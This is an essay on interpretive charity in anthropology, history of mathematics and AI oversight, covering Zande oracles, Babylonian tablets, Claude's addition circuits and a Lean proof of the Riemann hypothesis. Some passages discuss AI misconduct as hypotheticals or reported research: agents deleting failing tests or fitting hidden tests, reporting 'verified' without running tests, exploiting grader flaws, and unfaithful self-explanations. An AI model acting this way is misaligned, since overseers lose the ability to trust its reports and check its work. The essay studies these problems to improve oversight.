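Azande consulted the poison oracle, *benge*, to identify a witch. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes the poison as similar to strychnine and made from the root of a creeper. Another of Evans-Pritchard's photographs at the museum shows an operator pouring it into a fowl's beak while a second man questions the poison. The fowl's death or survival gave the answer. A proper consultation used a second fowl with the meanings reversed, so if death had meant "yes" the first time, survival meant "yes" the second time.

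Sometimes both fowls died, which meant the oracle had contradicted itself. The Azande then said that a witch had spoiled the poison, that someone had broken a taboo, or that the gatherer had picked the wrong plant. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) gives similar examples. If a witch-doctor's cure failed, people might think him a fraud, but nobody concluded that witch-doctors in general had no power. Evans-Pritchard argued that the mystical ideas supported one another, so a failure of one only confirmed another.

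The anthropologist Robin Horton thought that people defended such beliefs because they had no alternative theory, and giving up their only one would have left the world in chaos. The 1970 paper questions whether this needs explaining. Testing a general belief against events makes sense to people who think that unseen causes work with mechanical regularity. The Dinka of South Sudan could explain a failed sacrifice by saying that Divinity had refused it, and experiments are a poor way to test beliefs about a being that can refuse.

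### Winch, Gellner and Skinner

Evans-Pritchard also found a contradiction that the Azande did not try to resolve. They held that a man inherits witchcraft from his father. All the men of a clan descend through the male line from one ancestor, so if one of them is a witch, all of them should be. The Azande understood the argument but went on suspecting only a witch's close relatives.

The philosopher Peter Winch replied in a 1964 essay, which Lukes summarises in *Synopsis of Winch*. Winch held that standards of rationality differ between societies, and that Evans-Pritchard was wrong to measure witchcraft against science. In his view the Azande weren't trying to build a theory, and it was the European who made a mistake by pushing their ideas towards a contradiction they had no reason to reach. He thought magic might express an attitude to misfortune and offer ways to live with it and with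 the resentments it causes. Winch denied that this made all beliefs equally good. He argued that an interpreter must still look for consistency, but can learn what counts as consistent only from the surrounding way of life.

Winch has a good case about inheritance. The puzzle resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which a heap loses one grain at a time and never seems to stop being a heap. Most people aren't troubled by this and go on using the word. But Winch's account of magic fits badly with how the Azande argued. Evans-Pritchard's friend Kisanga, a skilled woodcarver, offered split bowls as proof that jealous neighbours were at work, and the boy with the sore foot gave reasons that he expected Evans-Pritchard to accept. Both seem to have been explaining what had happened.

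Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, objected to charity of this kind in *Concepts and Society* (1962). He argued that an interpreter who keeps adding context until every statement makes sense will never find one that doesn't, and that some doctrines serve a social function because they don't make sense. His example is an invented word, "boble", which people in an imaginary society apply both to anyone who is brave and generous and to anyone who holds a certain rank. A charitable translator would record two separate meanings and miss how using one word for both gives people of rank credit for virtues they needn't practise.

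Zande oracles offer some support for this. According to *Spiders In and Out of Court, or, 'The Long Legs of the Law'*, people could appeal from one poison oracle to another, and the final appeal was to the king's oracle, which worked in exactly the same way. Evans-Pritchard's article *Witchcraft* adds that vengeance had to go through the chief's oracles. If the king had executed someone, any relative who asked an oracle which witch had caused the death risked execution too. The arrangement plainly suited the king, and nothing about the poison explains why his oracle should be the most reliable.

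Evans-Pritchard reported such facts, but according to *Witchcraft and Selfcraft*, the anthropologist Max Gluckman complained that Evans-Pritchard had not connected Zande thought well enough with Zande social organisation. Geschiere's *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later* contrasts the orderly system Evans-Pritchard described with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft emphasise. Anthropologists of Evans-Pritchard's time wanted to counter Western prejudice by showing that other cultures had their own coherence. That was a decent motive, but it gave them a reason to find more order than was there.

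It is possible to find a social use for the oracle and still credit everyone with good sense. Leeson (2014), in *Oracles*, treats *benge* as a device for ending petty quarrels. Two neighbours have offended each other, and each can apologise or refuse. If only one apologises, he gets 0 and the other gets $y$. If both apologise, each gets $y/2$. If neither does, each gets $x$, a negative number. Without a way to coordinate, each refuses with probability

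$$p = \frac{y}{y-2x}$$

With $y = 4$ and $x = -2$, each man refuses half the time, so a quarter of quarrels continue and each gets 1 on average. If both trust an oracle that picks the guilty party at random, exactly one man apologises in each quarrel and each gets 2 on average.

The arithmetic is right, and it may help explain why the practice lasted. But Leeson assumes from the start that rational people don't keep institutions that fail them, which makes a favourable conclusion hard to avoid. The model also can't be an account of what the Azande thought they were doing, because a man who believed he was tossing a coin would have had no reason to accept its verdict on his guilt.

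Skinner's position in *Interpretation, Rationality and Truth* (2002) lies between Winch's and Gellner's. The historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie had described the fear of witches among the peasants of Languedoc as a kind of mass delirium and looked for social pressures that could have caused it. Skinner objected that Le Roy Ladurie had treated a false belief as an irrational one. If the peasants believed, like everyone they trusted, that the Bible was the word of God, it would have been strange for them to doubt its statement that witches exist. Skinner therefore argues that historians should first try to make a belief look as rational as they can. If they fail, they should ask what stopped the person from reasoning properly. A historian who assumes delirium from the start never finds out which kind of explanation is right.

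### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

Everyone in this dispute assumed that one way of thinking can differ deeply from another. The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that this could be true without limit. His *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues roughly as follows:

1. People have a conceptual scheme by having a language, and if two languages translate into each other, their speakers share a scheme.
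2. A wholly different scheme would therefore need a language that we could not translate at all.
3. To count as a scheme, it would have to organise the world or fit the evidence. We can say what it organises only by picking out things in our own terms, and fitting all the evidence amounts to being true.
4. An alien scheme would thus be a body of largely true sentences that we can't translate.
5. Our best account of truth depends on translation. To explain truth for German, we have to say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and that translates the sentence.
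6. We therefore can't make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

Davidson then considered schemes that differ only partly. Suppose a friend watches a boat that you would call a ketch and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged where the smaller mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can't tell which from his words alone, because they depend on both what he believes and what he means. An interpreter can find out one only by making assumptions about the other. Davidson concluded that interpreters have to assume speakers are mostly right, and that there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different opinions.

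Critics usually object to the second step, since people can learn a language without translating it, as children do and as Kuhn thought historians could. This also weakens the fifth step, because we may be able to explain truth for the foreign language in our own once we have borrowed its words. Davidson's argument then counts at most against schemes that nobody could learn, not against those that take years to learn.

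Chains of thought are largely in English, so overseers mostly face the yawl problem. If a model writes that it "verified" code it never ran, it may be wrong about what it did, or it may use "verified" to mean that it read the code through.

### Being right and being intelligible

Richard Grandy, another American philosopher, thought Davidson's sort of charity had the wrong aim. In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), he imagined Paul, who arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants Paul to be right will take him to mean the man in the garden, but Paul much more plausibly meant the man in front of him and made an understandable mistake.

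Under Grandy's principle of humanity, interpreters credit a speaker with beliefs and desires connected to each other and to the world much as their own are. They can attribute any number of errors to the speaker, provided that a person in the speaker's position could have made them. Aristotle, as Kuhn reads him, and the peasants Skinner discusses made errors of this kind.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli restated Aristotle's physics in modern terms, making clear that he was not looking at it from the perspective of Aristotle's own time. Much of it is a fair approximation for things moving through air or water, where heavy bodies often fall faster than light ones. Rovelli's version shows how far Aristotle was right, but we would still need Kuhn's kind of reading to learn what Aristotle meant by *kinesis*.

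### What supports charity towards a model

Evans-Pritchard could assume that a boy with a festering foot was in pain and wanted to know why. An overseer needs some other reason to assume that a model has beliefs and aims people can understand.

One possibility is to rely less on charity and more on the model's internal workings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to work from, whereas Chalmers wants to begin with the computational facts about an AI system, such as its activations, history and trained weights, along with relevant facts about its environment. Researchers would use these to work out the system's propositional attitudes, which are states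 such as believing or wanting something to be the case.

Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. "Kill" and "humans" could both be active because the system is representing the instruction not to kill humans, and a system that represents a war may expect one or have one as a goal. Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would distinguish these cases. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

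Chalmers describes two sorts of evidence about what an internal state represents: what tends to cause it, and what it goes on to cause. An interpreter with strong evidence of both sorts hardly needs charity. Researchers had both for a network trained on the board game Othello. They could tell from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece, and when they altered the activations to change the colour, the network made moves that suited a board with the new colour.

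But the researchers already knew the true position, and they had decided which squares to ask about. In ordinary work, nobody has a list of everything a model might believe. Chalmers also notes that the method works better for beliefs than for goals, which are often what overseers most want to know. He thinks a reliable log is a long way off, so for now overseers have to rely on charity where they lack evidence.

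Chalmers responds to the objection that AI psychology may be very unlike ours by arguing that a system with desires should at least tend to do what it believes will satisfy them, because that is part of what having beliefs and desires means. This seems right, but it rules out very little, because an interpreter can explain almost any action by almost any goal if they choose the beliefs to fit. A coding agent that deletes a failing test may want tidy code and think the test is out of date, or it may want a perfect score and think deleting the test will earn one.

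Training on human text gives an overseer more evidence for interpreting a model, because the model's use of words starts from human usage. Chalmers suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. This is a good reason to read a model's sentence in its ordinary sense until there is evidence against that reading. It is a weaker reason to think the sentence is true or well meant, because people also write lies, fiction and nonsense, and models learn from those too.

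Training on human text gives even less reason to expect a model's beliefs to fit together. *Mind and Method in the History of Ideas* (Bevir, 1997) argues that historians should begin by presuming that a person's beliefs are coherent, while accepting that they may turn out not to be. Bevir contrasts beliefs with a language, which can contain both "the room is square" and "the room is round" without anything being wrong. A model has learned from millions of people who disagreed with each other, so it may be more like a language than a person in this respect. Chalmers points out that a model's answers to many questions depend on how the prompt is worded, and suggests that it has no stable beliefs about those questions. It seems safer to presume coherence within one chain of thought than across many prompts.

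Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for charity in one respect. A model that developers have rewarded for correctly solving a certain kind of problem has probably become better at it. An overseer who finds a step that seems absurd in a successful solution has a reason like Kuhn's to look again. That reason doesn't extend far beyond those problems, because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another.

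In other respects, selection for reward weakens the case for assuming good sense. When training rewards only the final answer, the sentences before it can be false as well as drift from ordinary usage. Training also favours whatever earns the reward, even if the developers did not want it, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading program. An overseer can therefore assume that the model is good at getting rewards, but not that it is trying to do what its user asked.

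### How charity can hide a fault

One of Sullivan and Koller's small models wrote "2 - 25 = 23" on its way to a correct answer. Most readers will silently correct this to 25 − 2, and they may well be right. But the model could also have learned to subtract the smaller number from the larger whatever the problem says. Correcting the equation hides that possibility, but a different problem would reveal it. If someone has 2 dollars in the bank and spends 25, a model that only wrote the numbers in the wrong order should give a balance of −23, while one that always subtracts the smaller number from the larger should give 23.

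Gellner's objection suggests a worse case. A model might sometimes write "verified" after running tests and sometimes after only glancing at the code, while graders reward reports containing the word. A charitable overseer would conclude that the word has a strict and a loose sense, and judge every report accurate. But the ambiguity is the fault the overseer should be looking for, because it lets the model get credit for tests it never ran. Reward could produce this habit without any intent to deceive.

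Overseers can also protect a general belief about a model from contrary evidence, as the Azande protected their belief in their oracle. Someone who trusts the model can blame one bad action on an unclear instruction, the next on a faulty tool and the next on an unrealistic test. Each explanation may be true, but together they ensure that no evidence counts against the model. Someone who distrusts the model can likewise explain away every good action as a performance for whoever is watching.

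### Writing two readings side by side

As a precaution, overseers can write down a charitable and an uncharitable reading of the same passage, then list the situations in which the two readings predict different behaviour. This applies Kuhn's check to a model, although no study has yet measured whether it makes overseers more accurate.

Take the coding agent again, and suppose it has deleted a failing test with the note "removing obsolete test". The overseer should first find out whether the test was in fact obsolete. If it was, the two readings agree about what has already happened, but they disagree about other cases:

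| State of the test | The agent is tidying up | The agent wants every test to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete and failing | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| Obsolete and passing | Deletes it | Leaves it |
| Up to date and failing | Leaves it and fixes or reports the fault | Deletes it |
| Up to date and passing | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Studying the original chain of thought more closely may not help, because both readings were written to fit it. The overseer needs several cases from each of the two middle rows, and should write down the predictions before looking at the results. Ideally, a different person would write each reading, since someone who has just made sense of a passage will find it hard to attack.

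The results may fit neither column. If the agent deletes only tests that are both obsolete and failing, it might notice obsolete tests only when they fail, or it might be trying to get the tests to pass and delete one only when it has an excuse. The overseer then has to distinguish between these two readings. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that some rival interpretations may fit all possible behaviour equally well, but the ones that worry an overseer usually predict different behaviour in some situation. Until he knows which reading is right, he can report both and require the agent to ask before deleting tests, which does little harm if it was only tidying up.

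## Recovering the procedure behind a correct answer

Overseers are less likely to ask how a model reached a right answer than a wrong one. A right answer can also mislead them, because they usually know some way of reaching it and may assume the model used that method. Historians of mathematics made this mistake with Babylonian clay tablets for about fifty years.

### A square and its side

BM 13901, an Old Babylonian tablet (roughly 2000–1600 BCE) in the British Museum, contains worked problems about squares. In the first, the scribe adds the area of a square to its side, gets 3/4, and gives instructions for finding the side. The scribe says to take 1, halve it, and multiply the half by itself to get 1/4. Adding this to 3/4 gives 1, whose square root is 1. Subtracting the half gives the side, 1/2.

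The French Assyriologist François Thureau-Dangin published the tablet in 1936. Anyone who has solved quadratic equations at school will recognise the method. If the side is $x$, then

$$x^2 + x = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

$$x^2 + x + \tfrac{1}{4} = \left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 1$$

$$x = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The scribe's numbers all appear, in the same order. Thureau-Dangin, Otto Neugebauer and most historians after them concluded that the scribes did algebra with numbers, and that "square" and "side" were just names for the unknowns. After all, this scribe adds a length to an area, which makes no sense if he means real squares.

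In the 1980s the Danish historian Jens Høyrup began retranslating such tablets under a strict rule. The translator always uses the same English term for a given operation term, and a different one for each distinct term, however odd the result sounds. Two terms share a translation only if the tablets show that scribes treated them as the same, as when a Sumerian sign stands in for an Akkadian word. Høyrup's *Lengths, Widths, Surfaces* (2002) shows that earlier translators had lumped together operations the scribes kept apart.

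| Modern operation | Høyrup's translation | What the scribe does |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "accumulate" | Adds the measures of two things, even things of different kinds |
| Addition | "append" | Joins a piece onto something |
| Subtraction | "tear out" | Removes a piece from something that contains it |
| Subtraction | "exceed" | Compares two separate things and finds the difference |
| Multiplication | "steps of" | Multiplies two numbers, as in a multiplication table |
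| Multiplication | "raise" | Scales a quantity by some factor |
| Multiplication | "make hold" | Builds a rectangle from two sides |
| Multiplication | "repeat" | Takes several copies of a thing |

Both kinds of addition occur in the first problem. The scribe accumulates the area and the side, but he appends the 1/4 to the 3/4. He also calls the 1 at the start a "projection", which is a strange name for a coefficient. Høyrup found a procedure with real areas in which these words make sense:

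1. Start with a square of unknown side $s$, and let a rectangle of length $s$ and width 1 project from it. The rectangle's area is $s \times 1$, so the two areas together come to 3/4. This is how the scribe can add a side to an area.
2. Cut the rectangle lengthwise into two strips of width 1/2. Leave one where it is and move the other to the neighbouring side of the square. The result is an L-shape, still with area 3/4.
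3. The corner of the L is missing a small square, 1/2 by 1/2. Append this square, whose area is 1/4, and the whole is a square of area 1.
4. The large square has side 1. Tear out the 1/2 that the moved strip contributed, and $s$ is 1/2.

The equation and the areas give the same answer to this problem, but the equation also has a second solution, −3/2, which cutting and pasting areas cannot produce. A historian who credits the scribe with the equation then has to explain why the scribe overlooked that solution.

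"Tear out" may have been a dead metaphor, like "subtract", which in Latin meant to drag away from below. Keesing's warning about idioms applies here, and the tablets seldom have drawings of these steps. But dead metaphors tend to become interchangeable, and the scribes' terms did not. Høyrup also looked for places where someone moving areas would write differently from someone working with numbers. The problem on YBC 6967, a tablet at Yale, is to find two numbers with a product of 60 and a difference of 7. Near the end, the scribe has two copies of 8½ and has to add 3½ to one and subtract it from the other, which gives 12 and 5. Scribes usually put addition first, but this one subtracts first. The order makes no difference in arithmetic, but a person moving a strip has to remove it from one place before attaching it in another.

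### The dispute over Euclid's algebra

Sabetai Unguru, a historian of mathematics, had already attacked the same habit among historians of Greek mathematics. His 1975 article *On the Need to Rewrite the History of Greek Mathematics* argued against "geometric algebra", the view that parts of Euclid's *Elements* are algebra expressed as geometry. Euclid proves, for instance, that if you cut a line in two, the square on the whole line equals the squares on the two parts plus twice the rectangle they contain. Historians wrote this as $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$ and treated the formula as what Euclid meant. Unguru objected that algebra manipulates symbols according to rules, and that Euclid had no such symbols and reasoned about figures.

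The formulas also make Euclid look careless. Propositions 5 and 6 of Book II concern different figures. In one, a point divides a line that already has a midpoint, and in the other, someone extends the line. Euclid proves each separately. In symbols, with suitable letters, both become

$$(p+q)(p-q) + q^2 = p^2$$

and the second proof looks like a waste of papyrus.

Several eminent mathematicians replied in the same journal. B. L. van der Waerden (1976) defined algebra as handling expressions and solving equations, whatever the notation, and said these propositions made better sense as answers to algebraic problems than as geometry for its own sake. Hans Freudenthal (1977) argued that people did algebra long before they had symbols for it. André Weil (1978) mostly offered insults, comparing such critics to parasites living between two disciplines.

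The quarrel was partly over the word "algebra", and on that point the mathematicians had a reasonable case. Høyrup still calls the Babylonian technique algebra, because the scribe treats the unknown side as if he knew it and works back to its value. But van der Waerden also believed that the Greeks had adopted a numerical algebra from Babylonia and turned it into geometry. If the Babylonians were already rearranging areas, there was no numerical algebra for the Greeks to convert.

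Modern notation, like Rovelli's restatement of Aristotle's physics, is still useful for checking whether an ancient author was right. It also shows immediately that two of Euclid's propositions are related.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a similar mismatch in a model's arithmetic. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, worked out 36 + 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's activations using "features", patterns that each respond to something a person can usually name, and then graphed which features influenced which others. They test such graphs by suppressing or swapping features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

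The graph for this sum contained parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by feeding features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 into a feature for sums of about 92. Another dealt with the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Only one number is close to 92 and ends in 5, so the model wrote 95 without ever carrying a 1.

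When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, but separately learned to add through whatever internal changes made its answers more accurate. One sum is little evidence of how reliable models' reports on themselves are in general, but it shows that a model can explain a correct answer with a valid procedure that it did not use.

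Two other studies also found that models add by means other than carrying, but they described the process differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) found a "bag of heuristics" in several open models, such as neurons that respond when a result falls in a certain range. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three open models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation. These accounts may be compatible, since a rotation that repeats every ten numbers is one way to track a last digit. The models may also add in different ways, and neither study examined Claude.

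Anthropic's account has its own weaknesses. The second network imitates the model imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Feature names such as "near 60" are also the researchers' interpretations of patterns, and they could be as misleading as "multiply" was for four Babylonian operations.

An overseer who can't inspect the activations could look at mistakes on harder sums. A person who forgets to carry would get 85 for 36 + 59. A model that estimates the size of the answer poorly might also write 85, but it might equally write 105, or be off by ten on 32 + 54, which has no carry. Enough errors of the last two kinds would count against the schoolbook explanation.

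### What the checkers established about the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for functions that govern primes in arithmetic progressions.

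Lean's proof checker is a small core program called the kernel. Nobody has to read the proof for it to work, but people do have to make sure that they are checking the right thing. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the release, lists four conditions and explains how the proof met them:

- The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and specialists had vetted it.
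- The code has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code has to prove that exact statement, without quietly redefining a term. Two independent programs compared the statements.
- The proof has to be valid. Lean's own kernel and several others in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that an independent kernel had checked 1,484,729 declarations without an error. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved.

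Only the first condition still needs human judgement, and it can easily fail for less famous problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that a formal version may compile even though it assumes something impossible or proves less than its author intended. The study's safeguard is much like Høyrup's rule. One model translates the Lean statement back into literal mathematical English, with instructions to reproduce any departure from the original instead of correcting it. A separate judge then compares the translation with the original. If the translator corrected a wrong quantifier or supplied a missing hypothesis, the judge would miss the error.

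A valid formal proof may also differ from the written proof accompanying it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but anyone who reads the written proof to learn how the checked one works will learn a different argument. Alpöge's release avoids this problem only because it has no written proof.

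### Attempts to extract the ideas

The code consists of 175,187 files with almost no comments and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody can explain the proof from end to end, including Alpöge, who says he hasn't mastered large parts of it. Alpöge originally said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and that the true length is about 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

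People do know something about the outline. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and links them to the code. The route has three stages:

1. Arithmetic supplies an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. Up to a small correction, sums over primes up to $x$ stay below $x^{1/2}$ throughout stretches that begin as far out as anyone likes.
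2. A zero with real part $\beta$ greater than 1/2 would make such sums swing by roughly $x^{\beta}$, which would eventually break the limit. So there are no zeros to the right of the line.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each non-trivial zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

Mathematicians understand the last two stages well but have trouble with the first. Maier explains that the argument comes from Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem, which uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The chain's length grows in proportion to the square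 root of the length of the sum over primes. This gives a specialist some idea of where to look, but it is far from explaining why the limit holds.

Rubinstein has produced a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted by Claude, that states which steps are taken on trust. An AI-written guide to an AI-written proof could fluently describe a different procedure from the one in the proof, as Claude's account of its sum did. But mathematicians can compare the guide with the code, and both guides mark where they fall short of a proof.

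Others tried to make the proof shorter. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* ("Riemann hypothesis proof code slashed by 99.5%, only 76,000 lines left"), reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original, while the rest builds the tools it needs. Volunteers who deleted everything the final theorems didn't depend on could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions, a compact one with about 76,000 lines of code and a readable one with about 300,000 lines and explanatory notes.

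The new version proves exactly the same theorems, as Rubinstein's checks confirmed for the compact edition, but it is harder to say whether it is the same proof. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) points out that a kernel certifies correctness but cannot settle this question, which logicians have long studied as the problem of the identity of proofs. Sernau's team rewrote the original development, so its main line of argument probably survived. Still, someone who wants to know what Claude did in October should be as careful with the short version as with the equation for BM 13901.

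Even the original code records the finished argument, not the search that led to it. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador thinks that search looks like the brute force with which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, says that nobody can solve such problems by brute force, and compares the AI systems to a research team that proposes strategies, divides up the work and abandons dead ends. Zador's evidence is an automatically generated map of the fields the proof draws on, but a map of the result can't show which account is right. The exchanges between Alpöge and Claude would be much better evidence.

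### The argument over unreadable proofs

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The referees eventually said they were 99% sure of the proof, and Hales then led a project that spent years producing a formal one. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. A checked proof can meet that standard whether or not anyone enjoys reading it.

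Events on the day of Alpöge's release support him. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis, which was written without AI. People could read the proof, and one expert had been reading it for months. According to McBurnett, about ninety volunteers and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

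The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and something mathematicians can share. Traditionally, a proof lets anyone with the training check a claim without taking another person's word for it, and it passes on ideas that others can use. They are right that an unreadable proof passes on no ideas, but their point about trust is weaker, because people can run the checks themselves instead of taking Alpöge's word. Jay reports that the compact edition builds in an hour or two on an ordinary machine if Mathlib is already in place. People do have to trust the checking programs, but those are far easier to examine than 17 million lines of proof.

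Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, takes a position between these two. He thinks knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable, even if the proof is ugly. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see what made the answer true, he would consider the work unfinished.

The computer scientist Letovsky, in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), regards the complaints about insight as another case of people changing the standard once a machine succeeds. He also suggests measuring comprehensibility by how short a proof is when written in terms of concepts that mathematicians already share. This may be part of the answer, but Sernau's team made their readable edition about four times as long as their compact one, so readers apparently need some things that a compressor would remove.

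Terence Tao had anticipated this situation in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), written in August, where he warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He describes a sequence in which mathematicians find a proof, verify it, explain it, absorb it into their own work and finally put it into textbooks, by which time the result has been "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this last stage the most valuable.

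That seems right for mathematics, but people who want to recover a procedure need the first version of the proof. Tao himself notes that human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that AI polishing can remove them. A textbook version of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be the best way to learn why the hypothesis is true, but almost useless for learning how Claude reasons.

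### What an overseer needs besides the answer

A company that uses a model only to produce Lean proofs of vetted statements can check every proof with Lean's kernel, so how the model reasons doesn't matter. It can't check legal advice or a plan to reorganise a hospital this way, because nobody can write down in advance exactly what a correct answer would be.

When checks are occasional, overseers have to predict how the model will do on the cases they don't check, so they need to know its procedure at least roughly. Someone who believed that the scribe used an equation would expect him to cope with negative solutions, and someone who believed Claude's account of its addition would mispredict its mistakes. In both examples the mistaken account fits every correct answer, so more correct answers of the same kind won't expose it. As with the two readings of the coding agent, the overseer has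 to find cases where the procedures would give different results or trace the computation itself.

A certificate also covers only the answer, not what the model did to reach it. A program may pass every test because the model wrote good code, or because it found the hidden tests and wrote code to fit them. To tell which happened, an overseer needs the record of the model's actions, including the failed attempts that a tidy final report would omit.

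Overseers can apply Høyrup's translation rule when they summarise that record or have another model do so. If a chain of thought contains "reward", "grade" and "score", the summary should keep all three words until there is evidence that the model uses them interchangeably, as it apparently did in OpenAI's survey scenario. The summariser also needs instructions to keep odd steps, such as "2 - 25 = 23", as the model wrote them and to put any correction in a separate note. Such summaries will be about as awkward to read as Høyrup's translations, and nobody has yet tested whether overseers who use them judge models more accurately.

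## Questioning the thinker, and reading answers given under pressure

Unlike a historian of Machiavelli, an overseer can ask a model what it meant by "scoreboard". The answer may be worthless, as Claude's was when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. Ethnographers and historians of the Inquisition know a good deal about such answers, because their witnesses also often spoke to someone who had power over them, paid them, or hoped to hear a particular thing.

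### The inquisitors and the benandanti

Carlo Ginzburg took up this problem in *The Inquisitor as Anthropologist* (1989; published in Spanish as *El inquisidor como antropólogo*, 1991). An inquisitor, like an ethnographer, questioned people whose beliefs he did not share, while someone wrote down the exchange. Ginzburg therefore read trial records as dialogues, though in most of them the accused merely echo the judge. A judge convinced that witches worship the devil at a sabbath asks who else was there, and a frightened suspect supplies names. A historian who quotes only the reply will mistake the judge's belief for the suspect's. Ginzburg valued the rare places where the answer does not fit the question.

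His best case came from Friuli, in north-eastern Italy. He told Serious Science that he had been ordering volumes from the archive almost at random when he found a 1583 interrogation that began "Are you a benandante?", a word he had never seen. The young peasant said he wasn't one, but that people said benandanti were born in a caul, the membrane that sometimes covers a newborn's head. Ginzburg (2013) explains in *Some Queries Addressed to Myself* that people who did call themselves benandanti said their spirits had to go out four times a year, carrying branches of fennel, to fight witches for the fertility of the fields.

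The inquisitors had no category for such people and took them for witches. Ginzburg's first book, *The Night Battles*, includes the 1580 questioning of Paolo Gasparotto, who had said that an angel summoned him to the battles. The inquisitor asked what the angel had promised him, and suggested women, food and dancing, the usual attractions of a sabbath. Gasparotto replied that the angel had promised him nothing. He said that the others danced, and that he had seen them because he was fighting them.

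During fifty years of such questions, backed by threats, the benandanti gradually adopted the inquisitors' picture. Their accounts of battles with fennel turned into something close to the standard sabbath. A historian who had only the records of the late trials would conclude that Friuli was full of devil-worshippers.

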